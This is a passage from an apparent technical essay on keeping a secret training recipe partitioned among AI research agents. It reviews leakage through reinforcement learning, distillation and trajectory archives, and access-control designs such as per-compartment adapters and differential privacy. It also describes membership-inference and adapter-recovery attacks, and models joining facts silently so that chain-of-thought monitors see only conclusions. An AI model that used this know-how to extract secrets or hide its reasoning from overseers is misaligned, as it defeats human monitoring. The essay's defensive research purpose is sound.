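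Reinforcement learning can also expose secrets already in the weights. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (Zhang and Mireshghallah, 2026) used 1,052 factual questions with no private information as training data. It then asked for the email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails became public during an investigation. The test left out addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name. The table shows the share of addresses that each model produced correctly at least once in ten attempts, using the most successful of five wordings of the question.

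| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The models were not just guessing more freely. Their success rate stayed at zero on 100 invented employees with invented addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often after training as before, and when it chose which addresses to list, 82% were genuine both times. General knowledge scores stayed roughly level during training, so an ordinary check before release would have found nothing wrong.

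The gains are somewhat inflated because Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model's best-recall checkpoint. They tested only one kind of secret, from a collection that has been public for two decades and that the models had probably been trained on many times. But the pattern matters for any base model with traces of the recipe in its weights. Suppose the laboratory questions a new checkpoint about part B, gets nothing, and gives the checkpoint to all forty instances. A later round of training on harmless trivia could make part B easier to extract, even with no new leak between compartments. The laboratory would therefore have to repeat its test after every update, including updates on data with an empty label.

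### When only the teacher has the secret

In on-policy distillation, the student never receives the confidential text. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the method safer than imitation in mathematics, medicine and programming. For each training question, the teacher had a reference answer in its context and the student did not. The researchers then tried to identify which questions and answers had been used in training. For each of 15 students, they mixed 512 training records with 512 others.

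The obvious test asks how likely the student finds the reference answer. It barely worked. On one mathematics student, it separated the two groups with a score of 0.516, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The score is the chance that a randomly chosen training record looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen outsider.)

In the successful attack, Lu and colleagues had the student write eight new solutions to each question. They compared the student's probability for every token with the highest probability from eight reference models trained similarly but without that record. In the mathematics example, the student exceeded all eight on only 7% of tokens, but the largest excesses came mostly from records in the training set. Averaging over all tokens would have hidden these excesses. Across the 15 students, the attack scored 0.875 on average, against 0.614 for the best older method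 on each student. An attacker who could read only the student's text, without any probabilities, still scored between 0.66 and 0.85.

This attack can only confirm a guess. The attacker must already have the question and the answer, and learns whether they were used in training. The attack also requires eight trained reference models and knowledge of the training set-up, which an insider is more likely to have than a stranger. If a recipe has few possible versions, though, confirming a guess can reveal as much as a leak. An insider in compartment A who suspects that the schedule is one of 16 could in principle test each in turn. It is uncertain whether the attack could tell the true schedule from 15 similar ones, because the problems left out of training in the experiment were entirely different from those included.

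Auditors should worry more that the obvious test fails. An auditor who found that the new model gave part A's documents no higher probability than before, and concluded that the weights had kept nothing from them, could easily be wrong. Training only a small adapter lowered the attack's score on one student from between 0.85 and 0.97 to between 0.65 and 0.79, depending on the subject. Adding differential privacy, which limits what any one record contributes and adds noise, lowered the score to near chance but left little of the improvement in two of the three subjects.

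### A partition that fails months later

Suppose the laboratory maintains its partition without a mistake from January to June. An inspector in May would find frozen weights, clean starts and no shared writing. In July, the training team trains the next model on the archive. In September, all forty instances load the new checkpoint, so each begins work with whatever the training retained of parts A, B, C and D.

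No instance has opened a forbidden file, so the access logs look normal. The only suspicious event is a training job reading the archive, which is what the archive is for. To cover this failure, an isolation guarantee has to apply to the trajectories for as long as they exist, not only while the agents are working.

Using reinforcement learning during the project would not avoid the problem, because saved episodes can be used for supervised fine-tuning. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every attempt a model made during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They then trained the original base model to imitate those attempts in order, without using rewards or separating right answers from wrong ones. For a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, the imitator's scores on four benchmarks tracked those of the model trained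 with reinforcement learning to within about one percentage point on average.

A small fraction of the archive was often enough to recover most of the gain from training. On a set of logic puzzles, the base model started 71.9 points behind the fully trained one. Repeated training on only the last step's attempts, 0.1% of the total, cut the gap to 0.9 points. With a much smaller model on school arithmetic, one step was not enough, but the last 50 steps recovered most of the gain. In the mathematics run, the last step contained 4,096 attempts. Forty research agents that each ran one session a day would archive 5,000 trajectories between January and June, so taking only a modest sample of that archive would be a weak precaution.

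The count of one bit per episode no longer applies to such an archive. The original run needed a thousand rounds of trial and reward to improve, but its later attempts already show the improved behavior, and a model trained to imitate them learns from every token. A laboratory could confine the model from compartment A to that compartment, or even delete it, and still pass on its skills by leaving its trajectories where the training team can use them. Sheng and colleagues transferred skills to a smaller model in this way. They also trained a single student on the archives of two specialists, one in mathematics and one in logic puzzles, and it performed about as well as both. A pooled archive from compartments A and B would expose one model to the same kind of material.

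The imitators recovered skill, measured by scores on mathematics, science questions and puzzles. The models had at most 4 billion weights, and Sheng and colleagues did not check whether a fact from one saved attempt appeared in an unrelated conversation. Research trajectories contain both skills and facts. An agent trained on them might learn to avoid unstable mixtures without being able to state the proportions, and its choices would still reveal part of A to anyone who watched them.

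The delay can be longer than one model generation, because the new model will write code, answers and training examples that a later model may learn from. Barbero and colleagues note that because models reproduce their training data, a second model trained on the first one's output is partly learning from the original data. They also fine-tuned a model on about 930,000 examples drawn from OLMo 2, and it matched the original on most benchmarks but was clearly worse at following instructions. Deleting the archive in October is therefore too late if the September checkpoint has already produced data for its successor. Text generated by a model with labelled weights has to carry the same labels, even when the prompt contained nothing secret.

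### Traits in unrelated data

The training team might delete every passage about the four parts from the archive. This would help, but traces could remain in default values, file names and the order in which agents try things. A model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the best-known demonstration, a model instructed to love owls wrote plain lists of numbers. A copy of the same base model trained on those lists became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

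The effect occurs mainly when both models start from the same or very similar weights, which is normal for a laboratory that trains each model on its predecessor's work. But a liking for owls is a slight shift towards something the student already knew about, so the demonstration gives little reason to think that unrelated numbers could transmit exact proportions or a new network design. It is still a good reason to keep the labels on an archive after filtering it.

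## Whether a model joins parts it learned separately

A model may retain something about all four parts of the recipe without having learned the recipe as a whole. It might have learned the schedule from some trajectories and the architecture from others, none of which showed how the two work together. It could still combine them in three ways.

- **Joining in writing.** The model writes each part down, either because somebody asks or in the course of its own reasoning, and then works from that text.
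- **Silent joining.** The model combines the parts within its computation and writes only the conclusion.
- **Unstated use.** The combination improves the model's work, but the model can't say what it has combined.

Silent joining and unstated use are forms of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts that it learned in training but that do not appear in its current context.

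### Recall is enough for a leak

To join the parts in writing, a model only needs to recall each one. Once it has written down the schedule and the architecture, both are in its context, and it can reason about them as it would about any other text. An insider can also ask about each part separately and combine the answers themselves.

The isolation guarantee would fail even sooner because it covers each part, not just the whole recipe. If an instance in compartment C had an independent 10% chance of reciting each of the other three parts, an intruder would have a 0.1% chance of getting all three but a 27% chance of getting at least one.

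In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models could join separately learned facts with and without written reasoning. They invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 pairs, the models also trained on the combined question to learn how to answer such questions. The other 243 pairs were used for testing. When the models could reason step by step, they usually worked out where Russ's spouse was born, although the two facts had never appeared together. When they had to answer at once, all four did no better than chance, even though they recalled the single facts almost perfectly.

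Research agents reason at length in writing, so a model's failure to join facts without writing out its reasoning does little to protect a recipe. The failure matters more for monitoring the agents. A monitor can find the passage where a model joins facts in writing, but sees only the conclusion if the model joins them silently.

### Joining without writing

A language model computes each word by passing the text through layers in a fixed order. To answer the question about Russ at once, it has to retrieve Hay's name in one layer and use it in a later layer to look up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tested whether the model fails because training stored the two facts in the wrong order. They forced the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. They suspect instead that producing "Hay" as an answer, as the model was trained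 to do, requires a different internal representation from the one it needs to look something up about Hay.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares methods of changing single facts in three models, using linking entities that the base model had already learned. With ordinary fine-tuning and two other methods, the models correctly answered 36 to 45% of two-step questions when the layers doing the second lookup mostly read the link as the new entity, and 14 to 24% when they did not. A method that writes facts in a form those layers can read reached 71%. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which studies a way for models to update their own weights, also found that new facts can chain well. When its Qwen3 models had learned both facts, they chained two new facts about drugs 81 to 95% of the time, compared with 34 to 53% for two facts from their original training.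 The comparison isn't exact because the old facts were about countries and capitals, but it gives no reason to think that newly learned facts stay isolated.

Balesni and colleagues found two further cases in which models can join facts silently. Models beat chance if the two facts had appeared together in a training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded when only one fact was new. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, a model could sometimes name Scala's creator. Accuracy in these tests averaged about 20%, and the models knew the older fact only about 65% of the time. A model in a partitioned laboratory could therefore silently combine a secret about the schedule with public knowledge about optimisers before it learns a second secret.

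The strongest evidence that separate documents help comes from Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of these people also appeared in combined statements, such as one giving the birthday of somebody's friend. In the most successful set-up, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about people who had appeared in combined statements. It correctly answered 82% of one-step questions about people it knew only from single facts, but 1% of two-step questions about them.

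These models had fewer than a billion weights. Karmim and colleagues argue that more weights would not help, because a larger model would still lack the missing training example. They leave open whether it would be enough for related facts to occur in the same long document, without any example that joins them. A trajectory is a long document, and some trajectories in the laboratory's archive may contain two parts. The troubleshooting instances see two parts in a session, and a monitor or an old dreaming job may have seen all four.

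An agent can also create such a document itself. Suppose an instance recalls parts B and C, writes both down and works out how they fit together. If its trajectory goes into the archive, the next model trains on a text that already contains the connection, and may be able to use it without writing anything down. The laboratory should keep any trajectory that mentions two parts out of general training, even if it thinks the other trajectories are acceptable to include. Each compartment should also use its own code names, so that no unusual name links a trajectory in B to one in C.

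### Newer models

The models in these fine-tuning experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and silent reasoning has improved since. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this ability across 43 benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) They estimated how long people need to solve problems that a model gets right half the time without writing anything before its answer. That time was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and among frontier models it had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

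OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, appears to be well above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour. This range is very uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard problems to find its limit. The estimate therefore adds ten imaginary benchmarks with longer problems and assumes that Astra would fail all of them. Without these, the estimate is 2.5 hours. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some of the longer problems, so the range could be too low. Results on individual benchmarks don't depend on that assumption. On a test of chained lookups with up to ten steps, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%.

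*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 puzzles, most of which require several facts from memory. Four of the puzzles differ only in how they identify a capital city. In each, the model must then recall which inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number.

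| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital downstream on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the last capital downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's interface reported no written reasoning in any of the answers. The post estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps of this kind and Sol two or three. It suggests that Astra's design may explain the difference, since a "looped" model passes the text through the same layers more than once and so has several chances to look up a fact. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is correct, looping would remove one obstacle to joining facts without written reasoning.

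The test was informal, with 20 to 50 answers to each question, and it used facts that appear in many public documents. Neither post reports training Astra on two new facts in separate documents, the case where the older models failed completely, so a designer can't assume that Astra would fail too. Whoever monitors the agents should expect such a model to combine facts it knows well without showing how.

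### Facts that no document states

The two-step experiments taught the models each fact outright. A laboratory that filters its archive may have removed every outright statement of a secret, so the model would have to infer it from scattered evidence. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can do this with five tasks. Each task fine-tuned a model on many small observations, then asked about the hidden fact behind them. The model had to answer without the observations in its context and without writing out its reasoning. The table shows results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time.

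| Task | What the training examples show | What the model has to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances between a coded city and known cities | Which city it is | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Poor accuracy, but biases of 0.7 and 0.8 left a detectable difference in 22 of 24 trained models |
| Functions | One input and one output at a time | The rule, such as "add 14" | Wrote out most of the simple rules but struggled with more complex ones |
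| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Both rules | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

In the locations task, one of the coded places was "City 50337". A training example might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. On a map, one distance narrows the city to a circle, and two or three more distances leave a single point. The training data had about 5,000 such examples for each hidden city. Treutlein and colleagues added some error to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single example would reveal the city. After training, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris. When it had to choose the hidden city's typical food from a list that included dishes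 from neighbouring countries, it gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

The same model did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put the examples, up to 200 of them, in its context instead of training it on them. Again answering without written reasoning, it essentially failed at locations, coins and parity. They warn against concluding that training generally works better than giving examples in context, because they chose the tasks to demonstrate learning in the weights and did not try to improve the in-context method. GPT-4 also learned better from context than GPT-3.5 did.

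Still, the comparison affects how the laboratory should state its guarantee. For compartment C, the guarantee allowed any inference that a fresh copy of the base model could draw after reading part C. If the laboratory trains an adapter on C's trajectories, that adapter might pick up hints about part B that no reader would notice. The guarantee should then allow any inference that a copy trained only on part C could draw.

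It also limits what filtering can achieve. If the training team deletes the figure "18% code" from all 1,250 trajectories about the data mixture, hundreds of measurements that depend on it remain. In the coins task, telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and the model learned something about the difference from training even though no single flip revealed it.

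In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues doubted that this ability mattered much for safety yet. Results varied a lot from run to run and with the wording of the question, and the researchers thought that any dangerous use would require much more complex inferences. Their models were also weak at combining hidden facts, which a recipe requires. The models beat the baselines by only 20% when a question involved adding or subtracting two learned functions, and by only 6% when it involved applying one after the other. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so their doubt applied to the models of the time and is little evidence about Astra.

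A research agent could meet the evidence in a different order, with a description of part B already in its weights before it sees symptoms of it in its context, such as a training run that becomes unstable in an unusual way. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this kind of inference in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots: Pangolin, which always replies in German; Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers; and Axolotl, which prefers words that start with a vowel. They then showed the model a conversation in one of these styles, as if it had written the replies itself, and asked for its name. It could identify itself as Pangolin from the German replies but had trouble with the other two. After seeing Axolotl's replies, it was less likely to give that name than before. Replying in German is the most conspicuous of the three habits,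 so an agent might recognise a striking symptom of the new architecture but miss a subtle one.

### Using a result without being able to state it

The mixture task comes closest to a model using knowledge without stating it. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly but often failed to identify the two rules behind them. Similarly, a research agent might choose a stable schedule for the new architecture every time but give a textbook reason when asked why. Questions about the recipe would then fail to show that the agent was using it.

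Training on a description can help a model learn later, even if the model cannot yet connect the description with anything. Imran and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o on replies that used more and more words starting with a vowel. The version previously trained on text about Axolotl adopted this pattern more strongly than the other. Similarly, a model trained on notes about part B might arrive at the new architecture faster in its own experiments.

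Models can describe some of the behaviour they pick up from examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained only to make risky choices could, in some circumstances, report that they were risky. An insider who asks the agent about the schedule and gets no answer may therefore get one by asking it to describe its own habits.

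### Which parts need an experiment

How much joining the recipe requires depends on whether its parts affect one another. If the benefits of the four parts simply add up, then

**performance = benefit of A + benefit of B + benefit of C + benefit of D**

and the best choice for each part is the same whatever the others are. Anyone with a list of the four parts has the recipe. If B and C interact, the formula needs another term that depends on both, and the best schedule for one network may ruin the training of another.

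In the example, the parts would probably combine as follows.

| Parts | How they combine | Why |
|---|---|---|
| D with any other part | Mostly by listing | The model starts on these tasks only after its main training |
| A and B | Mostly by listing | A good mixture for one network is likely to suit another |
| A and C | By measurement | How much code the mixture can contain may depend on the size of the early steps |
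| B and C | By measurement | The new network is unstable early in training, and only a test shows how small the steps must be |

Someone who learns parts A and D can therefore use both immediately. Whether the same is true of B and C depends on how the laboratory did the work. If compartment C tuned its schedule through jobs that secretly ran on the new architecture, the schedule already accounts for the interaction. If it used a public architecture, the right schedule for the new one may not appear in any trajectory, in which case it can't be recalled.

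The best argument for scepticism is that the experiments on joining use simple facts with one right answer, such as a birthplace or a city, while a recipe is full of numbers and conditions, such as a step size that works only if code stays below a certain share of the data. Even with ordinary facts, training on raw text may help little. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) used a test of more than 10,000 questions about events of 2024 and found that further training on unlabelled text improved multi-step answers only marginally.

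Models also join unrelated ideas. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces both correct and false inferences to the same mechanism, in which training links two concepts whether or not one causes the other. A model that has often seen the new mixture alongside small early steps might conclude that one requires the other, when both only came from the same month's work. An intruder who extracted this false finding could not tell it from a real one.

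A research agent can, though, because it can run the experiment. Suppose three settings interact and each has 16 possible values. With no prior knowledge, the agent would have to search 4,096 combinations. If it starts from the best value each compartment found on its own and tries one step in either direction for each setting, it has only 27 to test. Ten instances could share that work at about three small training runs each, the kind they already do every day. The same runs would also reveal a false link.

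The results might not carry over to a full-sized model, and an outsider with only a stolen session has no computers to run the experiment on. The laboratory may also notice a run in compartment C that uses an architecture C should not know. But anyone who can read the log of the real training run doesn't need to repeat the experiment, because that run first combines the four parts and its log records measurements of how they interact. The log should therefore carry all four labels and stay out of the training archive.

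## Keeping weight updates inside a compartment

Most of the training archive is too useful to withhold from training, because each compartment's 1,250 trajectories are probably the best data available for the instances that work there. A laboratory can train on them and still keep the four parts of the recipe apart if it controls which weights each trajectory changes and which instances run on those weights. It has four main options, listed from strictest to loosest.

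| Option | What an instance in compartment C runs on | What training can teach it about part A |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each compartment | Weights trained on general material and C's trajectories | Only what C's own material implies |
| A separate adapter or module for each compartment | A common frozen base and C's own added weights | The same, if the software never loads another compartment's file |
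| One model, with random noise added during training | Weights trained on all four compartments | A provable limit, which weakens with every trajectory that mentions part A |
| One model, with controls on its answers | Weights trained on all four compartments | Anything in A's trajectories, although the model may not disclose it |

### Microsoft's rule

For the first option, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position*, a Microsoft paper, that an organisation should give a user a tuned model only if that user may see every document in the tuning data. The base model must be trained on public data. The tuning then adds only what the user could read directly, so nobody has to estimate how much the model memorised or whether it might paraphrase a secret.

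To apply the rule, Bhatt and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each document and user. A line joins a user to a document if the document's access list includes that user. They then look for a complete bipartite subgraph, or biclique, which is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user is joined to every document. A model trained on those documents is safe for those users because each of them is allowed to access every document in the set.

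Many bicliques usually exist, and choosing one involves a trade-off. A model for the whole company can learn only from documents that everybody may read, while a model that learns from every document may have no permitted users. One compromise is to choose the biclique with the most lines, which is the number of users multiplied by the number of documents. No known method finds it quickly in every large graph, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

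1. Take each distinct access list and collect every document that all the users on it may read.
2. Add any other user who may read all of those documents.
3. Count the lines and keep the biclique with the most.

This works well in companies where a few access lists govern many documents. Microsoft uses a version of it in Copilot Tuning, which lets large companies train models on their own files.

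In the four-part example, only a compartment's own ten instances may read its trajectories. Suppose the support instances, which handle no secrets, have added 500 general trajectories that all forty research instances may read.

| Training data | Trajectories | Research instances that may use the model | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 500 | 40 | 20,000 |
| General and one compartment | 1,750 | 10 | 17,500 |
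| General and two compartments | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 5,500 | 0 | 0 |

Using the shortcut would mean choosing the general model, which has learned nothing from the research. The laboratory should therefore identify the users first, then collect everything that all of them are allowed to read, which takes a single pass through the access lists. Doing this for each compartment gives four models. No compartment could use a joint model, although it would contain the most knowledge.

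The rule depends on correct access lists, and each trajectory's list must reflect everything its session read. If an instance in C once opened the old common store, C may no longer be allowed to train on that trajectory. The troubleshooting instances are also difficult to handle, since each may see any two parts in a session but never all four. If the access lists name them as readers of every part, the rule will allow them to use the joint model, because a list of who may open each document cannot express a limit on combinations.

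Bhatt and colleagues require everyone in an interaction to be cleared for the model's training data, and use a public model if no tuned model qualifies. An employee from compartment A who joins a session in C should therefore not get answers from C's model.

### One adapter for each compartment

Four full models mean four sets of weights to store, test and run. Adapters take far fewer resources, because all forty instances can share one frozen base.

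In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman and Van Durme tested this arrangement with pages from 21 websites, treating each site as if it had its own access rule. They trained one adapter per site on each of four base models with about 7 billion weights. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens.

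| Base model | Perplexity with every adapter available | Perplexity without the right adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 |

The gap may overstate how much the right adapter helps, because the restricted test used the next most relevant adapter rather than the plain base model, and a badly matched adapter can perform worse than no adapter. When the researchers picked the right adapter by hand, Mistral's perplexity fell to 1.4, so the adapter had nearly memorised its pages. An adapter trained on compartment A's trajectories could memorise them too, so it needs the same protection as the trajectories.

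The security of this method does not depend on those measurements. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) define access control as correct if the system answers using only weights that the user's own data changed and weights that no restricted data changed. Ordinary software can enforce this by checking which file it loads, without judging whether a sentence reveals a secret.

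Their proof assumes that users cannot tamper with their credentials. Research agents write and run code, so the laboratory has to enforce this. If an instance in C can open the folder that contains A's adapter, it can load the adapter into an experimental model and query it. The adapter files should be on servers that no agent can reach, and the software that starts sessions should choose the file from the same fixed table that it uses for memory stores. A compartment with a single adapter doesn't need to select one by comparing adapters with the user's question, as AdapterSwap does. AdapterSwap's first choice was right only 69 to 81% of the time.

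The training archive also needs to be divided by compartment. A training job for compartment A should be able to open only A's trajectories and the general ones. Otherwise, one wrong line in a script could train A's adapter on compartment B's trajectories, and nobody would see the mistake by looking at the adapter file.

Grimes, Kuo and colleagues separate updates even more finely in *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*. They confine what a model learns from each document to a separate small set of weights, which the operator can include or leave out for a single question. This would suit a laboratory whose access lists change often, although the evidence that a left-out document has no effect comes only from experiments.

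### Merging and distilling adapters

A troubleshooting instance that works on parts A and C would ideally use both adapters, but they are hard to combine. When Fleshman and Van Durme averaged the two most relevant adapters, Mistral's perplexity rose from 1.9 to 34.8, which was worse than having no access to the right adapter. Averaging three raised it to 43.0. Gemma's perplexity rose from 3.1 to 588 with two adapters and to 1,456 with three.

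Jayaraman and colleagues had similar trouble. Running several adapters side by side and averaging their effects caused a "catastrophic" loss of performance beyond two data sources. Merging the adapters into one file before use was more stable, but performance still fell as they merged more. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier, 2025) instead merges the adapters' responses, weighting each by how closely its adapter's data match the question. This matched or exceeded the best existing ways of mixing adapters.

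The best results in *Permissioned LLMs* came from training a new adapter on the pooled data for each permitted combination of sources. This can require many training jobs, because n sources have up to 2ⁿ combinations. But four parts have only six pairs, so a laboratory that wanted one adapter for every pair would need six more training jobs, each on 2,500 trajectories plus the general ones.

A merged adapter carries the labels of everything that went into it, even if it performs badly. In the simplest case, the laboratory averages the weight changes from adapters A and C:

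**M = (A + C) / 2**

Somebody in compartment C who obtains the merged file M and already has C's adapter can recover A's adapter exactly:

**A = 2M − C**

Averaging all four gives slightly more protection, since the same person would recover only the sum of the other three. They may still be able to extract secrets from that sum.

An adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained for, so all four become obsolete whenever the laboratory adopts a new base. The safe way to replace them is to train four new adapters, each from its own compartment's archive, on a base that has learned nothing from any of the archives. The laboratory will again be tempted to merge, because the quickest way to keep the old adapters' benefits is distillation, in which the new base learns from the answers of the four adapted models. This can transfer most of their skill, as Sheng and colleagues showed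 by distilling two specialists into a single student. But the new base would then carry all four labels, which makes it the joint model that no compartment may use.

### Separately trained modules

An adapter may be too small to absorb a very large collection of documents. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives each data owner a much larger module. It uses a mixture of experts, a network with several parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

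Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each owner starts with a copy of a public model, freezes its weights, and trains only one new expert and the small part of the router that decides when to use it. Every expert learns to work beside the same frozen public model, so the experts also work together when somebody later combines them. The operator can remove an expert at any time, and no trace of its data remains in the rest of the model.

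Shi and colleagues compared several models on 24 tasks. The private data were mathematics, code and educational texts.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Whole model trained further on code alone | 27.5 |
| FlexOlmo, with separately trained experts | 47.8 |
| Joint training on all the data, same amount of computation | 46.3 |
| Joint training on all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

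FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of the best joint model's gain without pooling the data. The code score also shows that training a full model for each compartment on narrow data can damage abilities the base model already had.

A partitioned laboratory would not get the full 47.8, because that model runs all the experts at once and an instance in compartment C may run only the public expert and C's own. The modules also suit larger archives than the laboratory is likely to have. Each owner in the experiment trained on 50 billion tokens, and the 1,250 trajectories from one compartment would have to average 40 million tokens each to match that.

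The researchers also measured leakage. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and sampled ten continuations. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on these documents, 1.6% for a full model trained on them, and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. These rates are low, but they count only near-copies, and a recipe can also leak in a paraphrase. A model also memorizes a finding that appears in a thousand trajectories more easily than a page it has read three times.

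The optional step of tuning the router after combining the experts would be unsafe in a partition. For this step, each owner selects public documents that resemble its private ones, and a list of those resembling compartment A's work could reveal a good deal about the data mixture. The step raised the average score by only 1.1 points, and a compartment that runs only its own expert does not need it.

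AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a related approach that uses less compute, in which one training run steers different kinds of data into different modules. The resulting model performs approximately as well as several models trained on separately filtered data. But a single run has to train on all four compartments' trajectories, so the partition would depend on the steering working perfectly.

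### Adding noise to training

All forty instances could share one model if training strictly limited what the weights retained from each compartment. Differential privacy is the standard way to define such a limit. Take two archives, D and D′, that are identical except for one trajectory, and let S be any set of weights that training might produce. Training is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

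**P(training on D gives weights in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives weights in S) + δ**

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one trajectory can change the probability of any outcome, to a factor of at most e^ε. The number δ (delta) is roughly the small chance that this limit fails. If ε is 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. Ignoring δ, someone who starts out 50% sure that a certain trajectory was in the archive can then become at most 62% sure, however long they study the weights.

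The training program calculates separately how each trajectory would change the weights. It shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length (clipping), sums the changes, and adds random noise to the total. Clipping keeps any one trajectory from having a large influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains.

The guarantee also applies to later uses of the model. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey of privacy methods, *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, that anything computed from the protected result and public inputs has the same bound. The laboratory could distil the model into a successor a year later without weakening the bound, provided it did not reuse the original trajectories.

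However, the definition protects one trajectory, while a part of the recipe usually appears in many. Protection for a set of k trajectories is called group privacy. The general conversion, which Lin and colleagues give, replaces the two numbers as follows:

**ε becomes k × ε**

**δ becomes δ × (1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^(k−1)ε)**

Suppose the laboratory trains with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001 per trajectory, a fairly strict setting. The protection for a part then depends on how many trajectories contain it.

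| Trajectories that contain the part | ε for the part | Largest change in the odds | δ for the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 12 times | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 5 | 148 times | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 10 | about 22,000 times | 0.034 |
| 27 | 13.5 | about 730,000 times | above 1 |

With 20 trajectories, the weights could make one version of the part look about 22,000 times as likely as another. If the secret is one of 16 equally likely schedules, an observer's confidence in one of them could rise from 6% to more than 99.9%. Even that limit may not hold, because the formula also allows for a failure term, δ, of 3.4%. At 27 trajectories, δ exceeds 1 and the formula guarantees nothing, and Compartment A's archive has 1,250 trajectories about the data mixture.

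These numbers are upper limits, and the real leakage may be much lower. For instance, Lu and colleagues' attack on distilled models did little better than guessing against this method. But a laboratory that chooses the method for its proof cannot then rely on the real leakage being lower than the proven limit.

Differential privacy does almost the reverse of what the laboratory needs to protect a secret recipe. Computer scientists developed it so that the holder of a dataset could publish what a whole population shows without revealing any one person's data. A medical study should be able to report that a drug works, because that result does not depend on any single patient. In the research archive, each trajectory corresponds to a patient, and a finding that many runs confirm corresponds to the drug's effect. The method would therefore hide an odd remark or a password that appears in one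 session, but let through a conclusion, such as the recipe, that hundreds of experiments support.

The laboratory can answer this objection by making the compartment the unit of protection, so that all of compartment A's trajectories count as a single record. Lin and colleagues note that a method designed for the group can give a different bound from the general conversion, and their survey includes a version for adapters that clips each user's combined contribution. Here the training program would combine everything from one compartment into a single weight update, clip it, and add noise. Even if part A appeared in all 1,250 trajectories, ε would stay at 0.5 for the compartment as a whole.

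This works mathematically, but four groups are far too few. Suppose the program clips each compartment's change to a length of 1. Replacing A's whole archive could then move the sum by at most 2. With the standard formula for normally distributed noise, one training step needs a standard deviation of

**2 × √(2 × ln(1.25/δ)) / ε ≈ 21**

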